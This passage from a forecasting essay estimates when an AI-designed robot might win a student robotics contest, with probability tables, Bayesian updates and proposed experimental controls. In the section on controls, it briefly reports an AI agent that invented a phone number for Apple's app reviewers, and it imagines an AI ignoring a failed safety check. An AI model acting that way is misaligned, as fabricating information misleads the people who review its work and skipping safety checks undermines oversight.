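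Forecasters think robots that can beat humans at football are further off. Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *Robots beat humans in football* (2023) gave a median date of December 2044. Those robots would have to outrun human athletes, while an AI-designed competition robot only has to beat machines built by students.

### Estimates for 2027 and 2030

The estimates below are the author's judgement, based on the draft resolution criteria. Each gives the chance of at least one win anywhere in the world by the end of the year shown, so later figures cover more entries. An exhibition counts if the robot plays a full tournament schedule.

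The first table is for a small class contest with 12 to 16 student robots.

| Version and deadline | Attempt | Allowed | Works | Wins | Result | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-as-hands, 2027 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 11% | 3–25% |
| Driverless, 2027 | 35% | 75% | 60% | 35% | 6% | 1–15% |
| Fully automated, 2027 | 5% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | under 1% |
| People-as-hands, 2030 | 85% | 85% | 95% | 80% | 55% | 25–75% |
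| Driverless, 2030 | 75% | 85% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 15–65% |
| Fully automated, 2030 | 30% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 1–15% |

The second is for a major international title, meaning ABU Robocon or the world championship in VEX U or VEX AI.

| Version and deadline | Attempt | Allowed | Works | Wins | Result | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-as-hands, 2027 | 15% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.2% | under 2% |
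| Driverless, 2027 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | under 1% |
| Fully automated, 2027 | 1% | 40% | 5% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.5% |
| People-as-hands, 2030 | 60% | 50% | 75% | 40% | 9% | 2–25% |
| Driverless, 2030 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% | 6% | 1–20% |
| Fully automated, 2030 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% | under 2% |

An attempt at a class contest by the end of 2027 has about an even chance. The MIT experiment came from the mechanical engineering department, which also teaches 2.007, and a class entry needs little money. But nobody appears to have announced one, and an informal attempt without a full log wouldn't count. Several more academic years will have passed by 2030, and better models should make an entry less work. A Robocon or VEX campaign takes most of a year and a much larger workshop, so fewer sponsors will try.

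Permission is easier to get in a class because one instructor can approve an exhibition. The large contests are harder to enter because RECF and VEX have rules on student work and Robocon has domestic qualifiers. An international championship is also unlikely to give an exhibition robot a full schedule of matches.

The 75% probability of a class robot that works by 2027 is higher than the illustrative 0.6 because the AI may use up to 30 physical iterations, newer models are stronger than those used at MIT, and more than one sponsor may try. The MIT robots designed for all ten obstacles crossed only two to six of them in reality, which keeps the estimate from being higher. The probability for a driverless robot is lower because no published experiment has tested an AI on body, sensors and program together.

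A robot that wins 80% of its matches has a 41% chance of winning a 16-robot knockout tournament, close to the 40% estimate for 2027. For an 80% chance of a tournament win by 2030, a single entry would have to win almost 95% of its matches. With four independent entries, each would need to win only 76%. The estimate assumes several entries and stronger AI, but allows for entries that fail for the same reason and for students who use the same models.

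The fully automated figures depend mostly on whether robots can assemble a machine they have never seen. The upper ends of those ranges are several times the calculated results because multiplying four small numbers can easily give too low an answer. For example, one unexpected advance in robot assembly would raise the first, third and fourth inputs together.

Anyone placing a bet should use the result column, because a single probability already accounts for uncertainty. The ranges show how far apart well-informed forecasters might reasonably be. For people-as-hands in a class contest by 2030, the lower inputs of 70%, 75%, 85% and 60% multiply to 27%, and the higher inputs of 95%, 90%, 98% and 90% multiply to 75%. Moving all four inputs together makes sense because fast AI progress would both improve the robots and encourage sponsors.

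Readers can check the tables against the conjunction rule. Every fully automated win is also a driverless win, and every driverless win also satisfies the people-as-hands version. So for the same contest and deadline, the fully automated version can't be more likely than the driverless version, and the driverless version can't be more likely than the people-as-hands version.

### What should change the estimates

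Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a probability. In terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the AI will win, divided by its probability if the AI won't.

The 11% estimate for people-as-hands in a class contest by the end of 2027 would rise if, by March 2027, a research group showed an AI-designed robot playing a complete past 2.007 game on the real field after no more than five physical iterations. If such a demonstration would appear in 60% of the futures that lead to a win but only 15% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4. Both percentages are judgements.

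The old odds are 0.11 / 0.89 ≈ 0.124. Multiplying by 4 gives about 0.49, which is a probability of 33%. Counting futures gives the same answer. Of 1,000 futures, the AI wins in 110, and the demonstration occurs in 66 of those. The demonstration also occurs in about 134 of the 890 futures without a win, so the AI wins in 66 of the about 200 futures with a demonstration, or 33%.

If March passes without a demonstration, the estimate should fall to about 5%, because the other 44 of the 110 futures in which the AI wins are among about 800 with no demonstration. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a demonstration should lower it when there is none, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to zero.

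The table gives rough changes for other observations, made by adjusting the inputs in the chain.

| Observation | Estimate affected | Inputs changed | Rough change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor begins a serious, public attempt at a named class contest | People-as-hands, class, 2027 | Attempt to 100% | 11% to 22% |
| One AI-designed robot crosses at least nine of the ten real MIT obstacles | People-as-hands, class, 2027 | Works to 90%, wins to 45% | 11% to 15% |
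| A survey finds that most student teams already use coding agents well | People-as-hands, class, 2027 | Wins to 30% | 11% to 8% |
| A major organiser opens its championship to AI entries | People-as-hands, international, 2030 | Allowed to 80% | 9% to 14% |
| Robots build an unfamiliar motorised machine of about 100 parts from drawings, without help | Fully automated, class, 2030 | Attempt to 50%, works to 70% | 4% to 11% |

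Some of these observations would probably occur together. A company that announces an entry may already have privately tested a working robot, so its announcement would also be evidence about the engineering. A forecaster who sees both the announcement and a video of that robot should not count the same evidence twice.

How much a failed entry should change the forecast depends on how the robot failed. If it lost a close final, the failure is only weak evidence against the AI's engineering, and the result may encourage the sponsor to return. If it could not score after 30 physical iterations, forecasters should sharply lower their estimates of the AI producing a working robot for every contest, including those in later years.

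## What a win would and would not test

A robot could win a contest for reasons that have little to do with AI's engineering ability. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, sees this problem in any milestone based on an AI's first success at something. The AI may succeed by a fluke, or because the test defines success loosely. His example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of stories, poems and imagined conversations by a program called Racter. On a loose definition, the book made AI a published author of fiction over 40 years ago. But Newman calls it little more than a stunt, because its only attraction was that a computer had written it, and Racter had none of the abilities an author normally needs.

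An AI-designed robot could also win without showing much about the AI's ability. Most of the opposing robots might not work, as at Cedarville's contest. The AI might copy a design that another team had shown online, or a skilled driver might win with a mediocre robot. Builders might correct the AI's mistakes without telling anyone. Or the strongest opponents might knock each other out before they met the AI's robot.

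The draft resolution criteria deal with some of these problems, but no rule can exclude luck. Suppose a strong AI entry wins 90% of its matches, an average one wins 50%, and the matches are independent. The two entries' chances are then as follows.

| Result | Strong entry | Average entry | How many times likelier for the strong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins an 8-robot knockout | 73% | 13% | 5.8 |
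| Wins a 32-robot knockout | 59% | 3% | 19 |
| Wins two separate 8-robot knockouts | 53% | 1.6% | 34 |
| Enters ten 8-robot knockouts and wins at least one | over 99.9% | 74% | 1.4 |

Winning two small contests is better evidence than winning one larger one. But if a sponsor enters ten small contests and publicises only the one it wins, that win is almost no evidence, because an average robot would probably have won one of them too.

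Copying is hard to detect because engineers who work separately often arrive at similar designs. In the MIT experiment, Nehme and colleagues compared each agent's designs with the most similar ones by the other agents. Of these closest matches, 47% were for the same obstacle, against 10% expected by chance. A resemblance to a student's robot is therefore weak evidence of copying unless odd details also match, such as a bracket that serves no purpose. The MIT agents had no web access. A sponsor could impose the same rule once the season starts, though the AI would still have learned older designs in training.

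### What each version would show

A clean win in the version where people act as the AI's hands would show that an AI can design and program a competitive robot from a rulebook and direct the people who build it, but not that AI can do any of the building.

A driverless win could also show that AI can design a robot's body, sensors and program to work together, depending on how the robot played. If it ran a fixed routine and then stopped, the win would be evidence of a reliable mechanism and a well-chosen strategy, but not of much sensing.

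A win in the fully automated version would be evidence about robotic assembly as well as engineering. A loss would be harder to interpret, because a good design could fail if a robot arm assembled it badly.

The choice of contest matters as much as the version. At the 2026 RoboCup robotics championships, 38 teams used humanoids from one manufacturer, Booster Robotics (Yang, 2026, *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title*). Tsinghua University's team won the final with one of these robots. Most teams used to build their own robots, but many of the best now buy them and concentrate on vision, decisions and teamwork. An AI could therefore win the humanoid league, like the RoboCup arm challenge, without designing a robot.

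### What a contest tests well

A good contest makes a team find out what the real problem is. Zhejiang University's *浙大学子，夺得国际赛冠亚军！* (2026) describes a design contest in which teams that mixed students from different countries had two weeks to build robots that collected and sorted coloured balls. The champions began with a claw that picked up one ball at a time, but the tower of balls kept collapsing. They switched to grabbing many balls at once and sorting them afterwards with a camera. The runners-up avoided the collapse by picking up balls with a small fan.

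Mistakes also waste a lot of time. Another team at the same event found that its 3D printer was not precise enough for a conveyor, so the students spent three days making a drive chain out of wood. The motor then turned out to be too weak to drive the conveyor. They gave up on the conveyor and built a shooting mechanism that did the work of two earlier mechanisms. Three days was almost a quarter of the time they had, and a wrong decision rarely uses up that much of the available time in an AI test.

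The deadline also causes problems. Just before the champions' first match, a soldered motor connection came off, and the team secured it with electrical tape. Their autonomous robot then drifted left and scored nothing. They corrected the code between matches and scored 9, 28 and 12 points in the next three.

Contests can also test whether a designer can balance conflicting goals. In NASA's Lunabotics contest, student robots dig simulated lunar soil and pile it into a mound called a berm. The judges also score weight, energy use, communications and autonomy. NASA (2026) reports that the University of Virginia won in 2026, although another team built the biggest berm. But Lunabotics awards points for a paper, a business plan and presentations too. A language model might gain a lot of points there without designing a better robot, so the milestone needs a contest that scores only the robot.

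A new game each year makes it hard to win by recalling an existing robot, because nobody has yet published the best design for a game released last month. An AI can still reuse old mechanisms, as human engineers do.

It is also hard to fake a robot that works. In simulation, a design can pass because the physics is wrong, as 15 early MIT designs did. Nehme and colleagues then judged the real runs themselves from video, whereas a contest has referees and opponents who will object to anything suspicious. It is much easier to hide that an engineer gave the AI its best ideas, because the robot on the field would look the same.

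### What a contest leaves untested

The people-as-hands version tests very little dexterity, because people do the fine work. It is also poor evidence about safety. A robot in a home has to be safe beside a child, but people can keep off the field while contest robots run, so their designers can mostly ignore the danger to people nearby. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that a humanoid that starts to fall must swing a leg forward very fast to catch itself, which makes it dangerous to stand near. He prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base.

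Contest robots do not have to last long either. Five two-minute matches take ten minutes. A factory robot that works 16 hours a day for 250 days a year runs for 4,000 hours, 24,000 times as long. The contest team also makes only one or two robots, while a manufacturer has to make thousands of copies from parts that vary slightly, at a price customers will pay.

A contest win would not show that an AI can find out what people want, as engineers developing a new product must, because the organisers supply the goal. Even a Robocon campaign also takes less than a year, while those engineers may need years to learn whether they chose well.

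### Other physical tests

Some tests cover what a contest leaves out. In the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Newman proposes a similar test in which a robot does laundry in several real homes that its developers have not seen. The robot may briefly ask the owner where things are, as a house-sitter would. Of the milestones he considered, only this one and a top result in the Putnam mathematics competition seemed to him to meet all his criteria.

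The RoboCup challenge on a commercial robot arm mainly tests how well a robot recognises and grips objects. The Korea Times reports that the winners, from the University of Seoul, used generative AI to propose several ways of grasping each object and chose the one most likely to succeed. The table compares these tests with others in the field.

| Test | Does the AI design a machine? | Does the robot do fine handling? | What is new to the AI? | Direct opponents? |
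|---|---|---|---|---|
| University contest, people-as-hands | Yes | Sometimes | The game and the opponents | Yes |
| MIT obstacle courses | Yes | No | The obstacle | No |
| RoboCup arm challenge | No | Yes | The arrangement of the objects | No |
| Holson's household challenges | No | Yes | Little, after hundreds of demonstrations | No |
| Assembling a model car from instructions | No | Yes | Little, if developers practise on the same kit | No |
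| Making coffee or doing laundry in a strange house | No | Yes | The house | No |

Winning MIT's 2.007 contest would not require an AI to control a hand that makes coffee, and a robot that could make coffee in every house in the country could still have been designed entirely by people. The obstacle courses are the closest substitute for a contest. They are easier to repeat and score, but they leave out opponents and the choice of which task to attempt.

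### A step towards self-sufficient AI?

People who agree about what AI can do today still disagree about how much its engineering ability would matter. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone called a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. The AIs would have to run robots that repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

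*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* summarises the argument that AI could change the economy quickly. Economic growth has risen from about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to about 2% now, partly because a larger population did more research, which in turn supported a larger population. If AI could do both the thinking and the physical work of making more AI, growth could speed up again.

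On this view, a robot contest is a very small version of one part of the job, because the AI has to invent a machine that solves a new physical problem. But in the people-as-hands version, people supply the labour that a self-sufficient AI would have to replace. The fully automated version is more relevant, but the motors, batteries and circuit boards would still come from factories that people run.

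The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI might never happen. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but rarely write down. A builder uses it when sanding a tight hole until the axle fits. If a contest robot works only when its builders use their own judgement, the AI is relying on knowledge it does not have.

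Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. This develops the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In one of their examples, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to speed up the trials.

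AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, expresses the same idea through Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

The student team described earlier spends two days of its weekly cycle on design and five on other work, so f is 2/7. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, s is 100 and the team works only 1.4 times as fast overall. If machines also halve the time the other work takes, the team works 2.8 times as fast.

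Cotra doubts that such bottlenecks would last. She expects physical limits, regulation and culture to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the systems are capable, because AI companies are so eager to automate. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how quickly the other five days would shrink. A people-as-hands win would not settle this, because it would test only the two days of design. We would learn more from how long manufacturers take, after such a win, to let AI design machines without an engineer checking the work.

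### Between verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Much of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results.

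AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents had some good ideas but dropped them after weak tests. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats. This is early evidence, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The behavior resembles what happened at MIT, where agents stuck on an obstacle usually kept adjusting the same machine.

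A robotics contest shares features with both kinds of task. Success is easy to check because a referee counts the points. But the choice of what to build is open-ended, and a team may not find out until its first match that it chose badly.

A good simulator makes the contest more like a coding task, since the AI can score thousands of designs before anyone builds one. A company could also invent thousands of games and train a model on them with automatic scoring. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues warn in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. An AI trained this way might win robotics contests and still be bad at choosing research questions. A win by a general-purpose model with no special training would be much stronger evidence that the gap is closing, so the sponsor should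 disclose how the model was trained.

### Controls that would make a win informative

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy tests in real settings. Evaluators usually run each one only once or a few times, so they learn little from a success or failure alone. The researchers advise evaluators to specify what they are measuring, do dry runs, record every human intervention and publish the logs.

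Their first test shows why logs matter. An AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. They found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, who approved the app anyway. A contest log could similarly show that a builder had suggested the winning mechanism, or that the AI had ignored a failed safety check.

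The most useful addition would be a student team that works under the same limits as the AI. It would start on the same day, with the same budget and number of physical iterations, and other people would build its robot from written instructions. Ordinary student teams do not work under these limits, so a win or loss against them could reflect that difference as well as engineering ability. Nehme and colleagues compared their agents with search programs and single model calls, but not with people. Several student teams would be better than one, which might be unusually good or bad, and some should have AI tools and some should not.

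The same workers should build all these robots without knowing which designs came from the AI. People who want the AI to succeed may assemble its robot more carefully, and people who resent it may work less carefully. A language model's instructions might be easy to recognise, so somebody outside the workshop should put all the instructions into the same format.

The sponsor could also repeat the project with less feedback to find out what the AI's success depends on. One run would have no simulator, another would have a simulator but no physical tests, and a third would include physical tests but report only whether the robot succeeded, without video. If the robots from these runs were nearly as good as the one that won, the AI already knew most of what it needed, but if they were much worse, it won by learning during the season.

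The MIT researchers ran a small test of whether agents benefit from their own notes. After each task, the agents wrote notes to use at the next difficulty level, and in some runs the researchers took the notes away. At level 2, Sonnet 5.5 passed four of ten tasks with its notes and three without, while GPT-6 Astra passed seven of eight with them and six without. At level 3, Sonnet 5.5 passed two of ten with notes and three without. The notes had no large effect, though a test this small could miss a moderate one. Contest engineers learn a great deal over a season, so it is worth testing on a larger scale whether agents can too.

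Finally, the sponsor should enter several contests with different games. Newman thinks an AI's first few discoveries could be due to unnoticed luck, but would regard successes across varied fields as strong evidence. Wins in a climbing contest, a ball-sorting contest and a digging contest would be much harder to attribute to luck than three wins in the same class contest.

### What repeated losses would show

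Losing a few tournaments would not prove that AI is bad at engineering. A robot that wins 80% of its matches still has a 20% chance of winning none of four 32-robot knockout tournaments, and a 6% chance of winning none of four with eight robots. Match results are better evidence of engineering ability than titles, and the pattern of failures is better evidence than either.

| Pattern across several losses | Most likely explanation |
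|---|---|
| Each mechanism works alone, but they interfere with one another | The AI is weak at integration, as in the MIT experiment |
| Robots pass in simulation and fail on the field | The simulator is inaccurate, or the AI trusts it too much |
| Robots work reliably but score too slowly | The AI chose a poor strategy |
| The student team under the same limits also loses | The limits are too strict for anyone to win |
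| Students who use the same AI model win | Human judgement still adds something to the AI's |

One season of losses could soon be out of date, because a new model may fix the problem. If several generations of models kept losing for the same reason while their simulation scores rose, that would support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view of the gap. It would be weaker evidence against Cotra's shorter timeline, because an AI running its own factories could rely on proven machines for much of the work and would not need to invent a new robot for a new game every year.
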